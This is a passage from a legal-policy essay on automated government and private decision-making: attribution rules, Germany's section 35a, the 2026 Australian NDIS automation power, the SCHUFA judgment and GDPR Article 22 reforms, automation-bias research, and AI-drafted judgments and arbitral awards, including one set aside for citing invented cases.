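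The second subsection is the attribution rule. OPC explains that a natural person must have ultimate responsibility for the decision, and that legislators typically achieve this by treating the system's decision as that person's. The statute identifies the person by position or title, such as the minister or the head of the agency. The words "is taken to be" create a legal fiction, since the Registrar never saw the application. Because of this fiction, the applicant knows whose decision to challenge, and the Registrar can't reply that she never reached a conclusion.

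If such a rule had authorised the template system in Pintarich to decide requests to waive interest, and had treated its decisions as the Deputy Commissioner's, the letter would have been a decision even if nobody meant it to be. But Pintarich might still have lost the benefit, because the third subsection would have let the Deputy Commissioner substitute a refusal. Officials ordinarily lose the power to change a decision once it is final, which is why the refugee applicant's arguments came too late. A power of substitution is an exception. It lets an agency correct a wrongful refusal without waiting for a court, but unless Parliament limits it, it also lets the agency withdraw something that a person has already relied on. Parliament could sensibly allow unfavourable substitutions only for a short time, or bar them once someone has borrowed money in reliance on the decision.

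The fourth subsection provides for review. In Australia, a tribunal conducting merits review decides the case afresh, while a court conducting judicial review decides only whether the decision was lawful. OPC tells agencies to consider whether a substituted decision will be open to merits review, and how substitution fits with any rule that requires an official to personally review decisions made by others. The attribution rule complicates personal review, because a Registrar who also hears complaints would be reviewing a program's decision that counts as her own.

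OPC also expects transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the details. The department proposed safeguards after Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts.

### Fixed criteria and discretion

In the boat example, Parliament has written the law so that it allows only one answer once the three facts are known, including whether the boat is under twelve metres long. The program can get a fact wrong, but its output involves no discretion. OPC distinguishes such objective criteria from decisions that involve judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether she has made reasonable efforts, or whether a course of action is in the public interest.

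Pintarich sought a waiver of interest under a section of the tax law that has three features people often lump together as discretion. The Commissioner "may" waive interest in some circumstances, which gives him a choice. One ground for a waiver is that it would be "fair and reasonable", which calls for an evaluation. The Commissioner must also be "satisfied" that a ground exists, which appears to require a state of mind. Calculating the interest owed on a known debt at a known rate requires none of these, so there is little reason for an official to do it by hand.

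One reason for treating discretion differently is that the legislature gave an official the choice so that the official could respond to circumstances the legislature didn't foresee. An agency defeats this purpose if it applies a fixed rule of its own to every case, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. OPC warns that Senate committees will look for fettering when a bill lets a system apply predetermined criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case. For example, if a programmer sets the system to refuse every waiver above $50,000, the programmer has decided all those cases in advance, though Parliament gave the decision to the Commissioner.

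This objection is weaker against a language model than against a table of thresholds. A model can read a letter about a twelve-year divorce and take it into account, which Celantano's template could not do. But mistakes in discretionary decisions are harder to detect, whoever makes them. If the program wrongly refuses to register an eleven-metre boat, anyone can show the error by measuring the boat. If it finds that a person has not made reasonable efforts, a reviewer may disagree but be unable to tell a bad judgement from a strict one. A tendency to be strict also affects every case the system decides, rather than only the cases of one official. OPC lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation, and the agency may take longer to notice them when the decisions are discretionary.

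The line between fixed criteria and judgement is not always sharp. Deciding whether someone "lives with a partner", for example, can require judgement when a couple has separated but still shares a house. A statute that appears to automate only fixed criteria can therefore leave some judgement to the software. The distinction is still useful because it separates cases in which the legislature has settled what should count from those in which it has left this to somebody else.

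### Germany's limit

German law makes this distinction a general condition. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea's online edition, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), which took effect in January 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is an official ruling on an individual case, such as a building permit.

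Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the facts are settled. A margin of assessment is the leeway German courts sometimes leave to an authority in applying a vague term, for example when examiners grade a candidate's work. Courts usually interpret vague terms themselves, so a German authority may have to evaluate something without having a margin of assessment. The second exclusion is therefore narrower than the evaluative judgement in the Australian guidance.

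Section 35a also requires another provision to permit automation in the field concerned, so the authority needs both that permission and a suitable type of decision. In Australia, OPC tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for discretionary decisions to be automated, and the Senate committees will examine the resulting provision, but Parliament can still approve it. The Bundestag can also override section 35a, which is an ordinary statute, but it would have to depart openly from its own general rule.

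Germany may soon change the rule itself. In its *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), the federal government announced that it would amend the Administrative Procedure Act to make AI easier to use, including by creating a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. With a general permission, authorities would no longer need a separate one in each field, but section 35a would still exclude discretionary decisions from full automation unless the Bundestag changed that too. The Bundestag has not yet changed the section. The amendments to the act in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee report from May, deal with matters such as electronic documents, evidence and deadlines. Austria also has a draft law that, according to its parliament's summary, covers fully automated official decisions and applications through a chatbot.

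### Australia's disability scheme

A bill that the Australian government introduced on 14 May 2026 goes much further than section 35a allows. It aims to control the growth of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and costs more than $50 billion a year. Most of the bill concerns eligibility, prices and fraud. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate inquiry that one division of Schedule 3 would also let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme automate a broad range of administrative action, including many types of decision.

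The bill expressly covered cases that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed", a phrase quoted in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, from the news digest Feedbagel. These match the tax provision's "may", "fair and reasonable" and "satisfied" almost exactly.

The new wording probably refers to a state of mind because many statutes give a power only to an official who is "satisfied" or "of the opinion" that something is so. After *Pintarich*, a lawyer could argue that an automated decision under such a statute is void because nobody was satisfied of anything. Parliament seems to have added the wording to block that argument, not to take a position on whether computers have minds. The decision's legal effect then doesn't depend on whether software can really be satisfied that a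 person needs a wheelchair.

Replacing an official with a system may affect judicial review. When a statute requires an official to be satisfied of something, a court can ask whether she understood the law correctly and whether a reasonable person could have reached her conclusion. If a system takes her place, the court will have to answer these questions from a record of inputs and outputs, or from an explanation that the system generates. Such a record might be fuller than an official's memory. At trial, Celantano could not remember his phone call with Pintarich. But a generated explanation may not describe what actually produced the result.

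The government and its critics described the purpose of the power very differently. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives examples of administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned that the bill would also allow a system to decide a person's support needs and access to funding. It objected that such decisions have no single right answer, and that the bill required guidance on automation without setting out what the guidance must contain. Automating routine payments did not require a clause about discretion and states of mind. The government may well intend to automate nothing more than those payments, but a later chief executive can use all the power Parliament has granted.

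On 1 July the House of Representatives added a requirement that the chief executive publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This lets participants find out about a system before it decides their cases, but it gives them no power to stop it. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, lists the Senate's changes. These concern fraud, debts and support for participants, among other things, but none concern automation, so the wording about discretion and states of mind probably survived.

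Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, as Asia Insurance Review reported in *Australia passes major NDIS overhaul* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the schedule containing the automation power takes effect on the seventh day after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an act. The memorandum also describes an independent review of the changes. The review's listed subjects include access to the scheme and rights of appeal, but not automation.

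### Does attribution create responsibility?

An attribution rule can make an NDIS refusal the chief executive's decision even if she has never heard of the applicant. Large organisations have always worked in a similar way. The Commissioner of Taxation delegated his power to the Deputy Commissioner, who authorised Celantano to use it, and the letter to Pintarich carried the name of a man who had not written it. The heads of large agencies would answer for very little if they answered only for what they had personally considered, so this responsibility should not be dismissed as existing only on paper.

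On this view, attribution creates responsibility because legal responsibility is largely about who must do what when something goes wrong. The named official has to defend the decision, comply with any court order and correct any mistakes. *Pintarich* shows how people can lose out without such a rule. The tax office won because it could show that nobody there had decided to waive the interest, and an attribution rule covering the letter would have made that evidence irrelevant.

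A sceptic would answer that human delegation ends with somebody who dealt with the case. Celantano told the court what he had typed, what he believed about his authority and what he had failed to read. His evidence explained what had happened, though it didn't help Pintarich. When a decision is solely automated, the chief executive has no such witness. Engineers can describe how they built the system, but they didn't consider the applicant. The chief executive is then answerable for a judgement that neither she nor anyone below her made.

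OPC's guidance requires a natural person to be responsible, but its list of usual nominees includes the agency itself, where the agency is a separate legal entity. An agency can pay compensation, but unlike a person, it can't be embarrassed before a parliamentary committee or lose its job. A statute that names only the agency therefore won't satisfy sceptics who want an individual to answer for a bad decision.

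Both answers seem right about different things. As with the speeding fine, the law can require somebody to correct a decision that nobody can explain. How much the lack of an explanation matters depends on the type of decision. The Registrar of boats can read her three criteria, check that the program applies them and accept in advance every result that follows. She then takes fairly full responsibility for the results, though she has seen none of the applications. The head of the NDIS agency can't do the same with a system that judges what support a person reasonably needs, because she doesn't know what judgements she is accepting. She could have staff examine a sample of the decisions and replace the bad ones, but she would be responsible for the rest without learning the reasons for them unless somebody complained.

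## When a score or recommendation becomes the decision

An agency can avoid some of these difficulties by having software recommend and an official decide. The software's output is only a claim about the case, such as "this applicant probably won't repay", and the official makes the declaration. Nobody needs a legal fiction to say whose decision it is, and the agency has a witness who considered the applicant. Even section 35a of the German act lets officials use software to prepare discretionary decisions.

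All this depends on the official actually making the decision. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, the software's claim settles the applicant's status in practice. European courts and legislators have addressed this problem mainly through data protection law, and the leading case arose from a loan.

### A score from one company, a refusal from another

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It predicts how likely a person is to repay from the past behaviour of a group of people with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors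 and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

Lucie, the imagined mortgage applicant, got her score and her refusal from the same bank, but OQ got hers from separate companies, so each could send her to the other for an explanation. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

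Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU read this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, or if she has explicitly consented. EU or national law may also authorise the decision, as long as that law protects the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let her express her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or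 ethnic origin. Whoever makes the automated decision must also give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. OQ wanted this information, and SCHUFA owed it to her only if its score counted as a decision.

### Why the court treated the score as a decision

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", so the court looked at the surrounding text. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and a decision "may include a measure" under the preamble. The court concluded that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It also found that the scoring was automated, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically.

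The score affected OQ significantly because of how lenders used it, although SCHUFA itself could not refuse her a loan. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA's scoring would then fall outside Article 22 and its safeguards. With the work divided between two companies, OQ would have no effective way to get an explanation of the scoring logic. She couldn't demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision, and lenders generally don't have that information.

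The court concluded that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA can produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. A German statute on scoring might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

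As in Lucie's case, only the refusal was a declaration, and the score remained a prediction. But a prediction can carry the legal duties of a decision if the people who receive it nearly always act on it. The European court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision because of its effect on the applicant, OQ, although SCHUFA described it as mere information. In *Pintarich*, the Australian court held that a letter that read like a decision wasn't one, because the tax officer hadn't gone through the mental process of making it. The rulings don't conflict, since the Australian court was deciding whether a waiver had taken effect and the European court was deciding who owed duties to OQ.

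The ruling is awkward for scoring agencies because their duties now depend on how their customers use the scores. If one bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score from SCHUFA is a decision at the first bank and perhaps only information at the second. The court called the score's role "determining" but gave no threshold. A lender probably can't free the agency from these duties by having a loan officer sign each refusal, since the test is how strongly the lender relies on the score.

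The court said more about explanations in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

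### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new text states when companies and authorities may make solely automated decisions, whereas the current text gives people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions remain, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording could matter in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

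The Commission's other change would have a clearer effect. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. On a strict reading of the current rule, automation is rarely "necessary" for a loan contract, because a bank can nearly always have a loan officer read the application. Under the proposal, the bank would still have to offer human intervention after the decision.

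The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change but not the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from a Council draft. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency explained in April that its compromise kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. The compromise dealt with contracts in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles and guides courts in reading them. In a draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital says that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it.

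The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely preserved an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The final wording is hard to predict because there are more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the privacy group noyb later analysed for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

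### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and it has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or special legal authority before it lets software take a significant decision. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it can't use the Act's new basis of "recognised legitimate interests" for this purpose. The general prohibition now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions.

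The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically without having to argue that automation is necessary, and the applicant's protection begins only after the refusal. This helps an applicant who notices a mistake and complains more than one who assumes the computer was right.

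Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The presence of a real human decision-maker determines whether the prohibition applies in the EU, but in Britain it usually determines only whether the person gets the safeguards. Either way, an organisation can gain by adding a reviewer, even one who does almost nothing. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it doesn't bind them because the CJEU gave it after Brexit.

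### How well people review algorithmic advice

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Researchers call the first mistake automation bias when it comes from trusting the machine too readily. Most laws that require human review seem to assume both mistakes are uncommon.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgments. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them a category for each that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggested category was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly about 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

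These two rates determine whether a review removes more errors than it adds. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that she replaces with something wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

For the experienced radiologists, *c* is 0.46 and *r* is 0.18, so their review helps only if the system is wrong more than 28% of the time. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. Reviewers with these rates would correct about 23 of the errors and introduce about 170 new ones. In practice, people would probably defer more to a system they knew to be this accurate, so they would introduce fewer new errors but also catch fewer of the original 50.

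More recent experiments with language models and hiring tools also found that people follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from a language model. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85% in the group with sound recommendations and 73% in the group with errors. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, and their training should have made them more careful than most users.

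In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When simulated recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates in up to about 90% of cases. An employer who relied on such reviewers to remove the software's bias would have left most of it in place.

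The work a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct errors as well as flag them were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Attitudes towards AI mattered even more, with sceptical participants catching more errors than those who liked AI.

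People can also trust an AI system too little. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI.

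These experiments differ in how closely they resemble an official's work. Someone sorting invented job candidates for a small payment has little reason to investigate. Planting errors in half of the difficult cases also exposes participants to more errors than most benefits officers see. But the participants in the medical studies were professionals working in their own field, so inexperience can't explain all of the results.

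### Ben Green's objection to oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that the evidence doesn't support these policies, because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. People don't reliably distinguish good outputs from bad ones, and explanations of an output often don't help.

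Green thinks such policies are worse than useless. A legislature may reject a faulty risk score as the sole basis for a decision but accept it once an official has the last word. The official's involvement makes the score look safe without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can also blame the official, who had little control over the software or her caseload. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

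The best evidence against his pessimism comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared these with the scores it should have shown. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike a participant who sees only a score and a short profile, they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for disagreeing.

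Crootof, Kaminski and Price give a different reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which is that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. An official may be there to treat an applicant with dignity, give reasons, slow the process down or take responsibility. Someone who is poor at spotting errors can still do some of these things well. But the three authors agree with Green that legislators often add a human without deciding what that person should do.

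Neither reply gives much support to merely requiring someone to approve each output. The Allegheny workers did well because their job gave them independent information, and an official can't listen to an applicant she never meets. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence about the particular arrangement, even if he is too pessimistic about what people can do.

### Telling a decision from a formality

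Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 with a token review, in which an employee routinely applies a profile without influencing the result. This standard is sensible but hard to check from outside, since any organisation can write in its procedures that staff consider all the data.

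Time is the easiest part of a review to measure. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims for payment over two months. They said software picked out the claims and the doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not deciding individual cases. Reviewers need a minimum amount of time to review a case at all, though more time doesn't guarantee a better review.

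She also needs information that the software's output doesn't contain. A loan officer who sees a SCHUFA score without the factors behind it can't find a mistake in it. If she also has the applicant's bank statements and can telephone him, she may discover that the score reflects a debt he has already paid.

Staff need to be able to depart from a system's output in practice, not only according to their job description. If an officer must write a page of reasons to reject a recommendation but can accept it by pressing one button, she will accept more of them, as the annotation experiment suggests. Managers can have the same effect by questioning only the staff who disagree with the software. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected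 fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the employees' involvement to be little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

Records of how often reviewers override a system show how they use their power to do so. From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Job centre clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Their review looks like a formality, especially since the software judged people's circumstances from a short questionnaire.

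A low rate can also mean that the software is usually right. The Registrar of boats would have little reason to overrule a program that correctly applies three fixed criteria. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good either, as the mammography figures show, and managers could produce one by giving staff a quota of disagreements. The rate becomes informative when someone knows which outputs were wrong. An agency can arrange this by adding cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and removing them before they affect anyone. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If benefits officers approve most of the planted mistakes, they are probably approving most of the real ones too.

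## Court judgments and arbitral awards drafted or made by AI

In many courts, law clerks have long drafted judgments for judges to correct, and these judgments are as binding as those a judge writes alone. A language model can produce such a draft in seconds, and some judges and arbitrators already use one. Courts have therefore had to consider how much of the work of deciding a case judges and arbitrators must do themselves.

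A judgment binds people because the law gives a particular person the power to decide cases of that kind, and that person hears both sides, reaches a decision and signs it. If someone without that power signs it, the judgment has no legal effect. A judgment with many other kinds of defect stays in force until a higher court overturns it.

An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties choose to settle their dispute instead of a court. Her decision, called an award, is binding because the parties agreed to arbitrate and the law requires courts to enforce it. The loser usually can't appeal, but he can ask a court to set the award aside on a few grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure. A mistake about the law is generally not one of them. The parties accept the risk of such a mistake partly because they chose the arbitrator. Some countries limit that choice. French law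 requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so the parties can't appoint an AI system.

### An award that cited invented cases

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool. This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog.

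Centre de santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care. In August 2019 it signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman asked for about $1,225,000 for the beds that were empty in between. The authority refused, and repeated its refusal on 3 November 2021.

A national agreement gave Osman, or its trade association ARIHQ, 90 days to object in writing. ARIHQ objected on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The parties then chose a lawyer, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten arbitrators. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the objection was late.

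Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day rule was unlawful. Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and does not let contracts change that period. Jeanniot replied that the rule was a different kind of deadline, which the parties were free to agree on. In support he cited three court judgments, an article by a legal scholar and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The judgments' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The closest real match for the award was a tribunal decision about a deadline set by statute, though Jeanniot had cited the award for a deadline set by contract.

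Sheehan rejected the argument about the 90-day rule. He could not have set the award aside for a legal error of this kind even if he had found one. He also pointed to a real 2012 judgment in which the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld a clause that allowed a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. If Jeanniot had relied on that case, he could have dismissed the claim in the same way, and his award would probably have stood.

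The applicants also argued that Jeanniot had not followed the arbitration procedure, because he had handed part of his decision to AI. Sheehan reasoned that people pick an arbitrator for her expertise and experience, so they can expect her to decide the case herself. He added that an arbitrator must keep her deliberations secret so that the award reflects only her opinion. He also quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. He concluded that the arbitrator must write the decision herself, though she may use clerks, researchers and translators or talk to colleagues as long as she remains responsible for the drafting.

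Santé Québec objected that the use of AI is not among the grounds for setting an award aside. Sheehan agreed, but said that a failure to follow the procedure is one of them. Santé Québec also argued that Sheehan needed expert evidence to find that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were false. Sheehan answered that a civil court only has to find that something is more likely than not, and that the parties had looked up the references. The false references were the only case law and scholarship that Jeanniot used to support his own analysis. Sheehan inferred from this that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

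Before undoing an award for a breach of procedure, the court has to weigh how serious the breach was in the particular arbitration, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the result. Here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked into them. Sheehan told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, so Osman got another chance to argue that its claim was in time, though it may well lose again.

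Sheehan refused to ban AI. He said other awards with false references or AI-drafted passages might survive if the tool had played a small part or dealt with a minor issue. A court hearing an ordinary appeal might also uphold a correct decision despite such a breach.

Some of his general remarks about the technology are weak. He described computer programs as following a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which fits the template in *Pintarich* better than it fits a language model. He also said that whatever a user enters becomes part of the tool's database and may appear in answers to other people, but this depends on the tool and its terms. The result doesn't depend on either remark, because Jeanniot's failure to check his sources is what counted against him.

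The judgment does not bind courts outside Quebec. But the rule Sheehan applied closely resembles rules in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, and in the United Nations' model law on arbitration. Wolters Kluwer notes that most courts applying those rules also look for a serious defect or an effect on the award, so they could follow his reasoning without changing their tests.

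### Whether writing the reasons is part of deciding

The false references prove that Jeanniot did not check what he signed, but they are weaker evidence that software decided the case. He had heard both sides, and he may have left the hearing convinced that an objection sent almost three years late should be rejected, then asked a chatbot to supply the reasons. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the judgment as forbidding arbitrators to delegate the reasoning and writing to anyone or anything else. On that reading, it wouldn't have helped Jeanniot to show that he had made up his own mind first.

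An Italian appeal court was more lenient. A civil judgment from Oristano, in Sardinia, contained a line that the judge had evidently copied from a chatbot: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasons paragraph in the style of a judgment." The losing company challenged the judgment, but the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in July 2026, according to Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza*. The court accepted that someone had used generative AI in the drafting, but held that this did not show the judge had delegated the interpretation of the law, the evaluation of the case or the decision. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

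The facts partly explain the different results. The news reports of the Oristano case mention a stray sentence but no invented authorities. The rest of that sentence also offers a paragraph that fits the approach the judge wants to take, which suggests that the judge had already chosen one. (This is slight evidence, since chatbots produce phrases like that whether or not the user has thought about anything.)

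But the courts also disagree about what a judge may delegate. In Cagliari it was enough that nobody had shown that the judge delegated the decision, even though a chatbot had written at least some of the reasons. Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of the decision. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* found both views among Sardinian lawyers. Massimo Orlando, who presides over the Cagliari appeal court, compared AI to a human assistant whose preparatory work the judge must check. Matteo Pinna, president of the city's bar association, said that judges show in their reasons that they have understood the case, and that a judge who delegates writing them won't notice when the argument fails.

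Pinna's argument is stronger in difficult cases. A judge who has to explain why she believes one witness over another may find that she can't, and she is less likely to discover this by reading a model's fluent explanation. In routine cases, the reasons may be so familiar that writing them out again doesn't test them. Orlando's comparison with an assistant is fair, but it depends on the judge checking the draft, and a judge who overlooks a chatbot's greeting in a judgment has not checked it closely. A tax court in Palermo made the same mistake in February 2026. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* argues that the real fault was that nobody had reread the text.

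The Cagliari approach also leaves the losing party with something very hard to prove. Celantano, the tax officer in *Pintarich*, could testify about what he had and hadn't decided, but judges ordinarily don't give evidence about their deliberations, so the loser has only the text of the judgment. If a judge lets a model decide everything, then deletes its greeting and checks its citations, the text will show no trace of it. As models invent fewer cases, the kind of evidence that persuaded Sheehan will become rarer, even if judges and arbitrators delegate more.

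The Italian lawyers' association ANF also called the Cagliari ruling blatantly contradictory, because courts have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented case law, Dire reported. The comparison is inexact if the Oristano judgment cited only real cases. Still, a judge can catch a lawyer's false citation, while a party who finds a judge's mistake has to pay for an appeal.

### Two American cases that left the question open

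In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges are immune from such lawsuits, even for mistaken or malicious rulings, unless the act was not a judicial one or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling with no human thought behind it is not a judicial act, which in Austin's terms is a claim that the ruling misfired.

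Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the complaint concerned a case before the state judge. Law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in Reason that her reasoning holds even if the allegation is true, which nobody has established. He added that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

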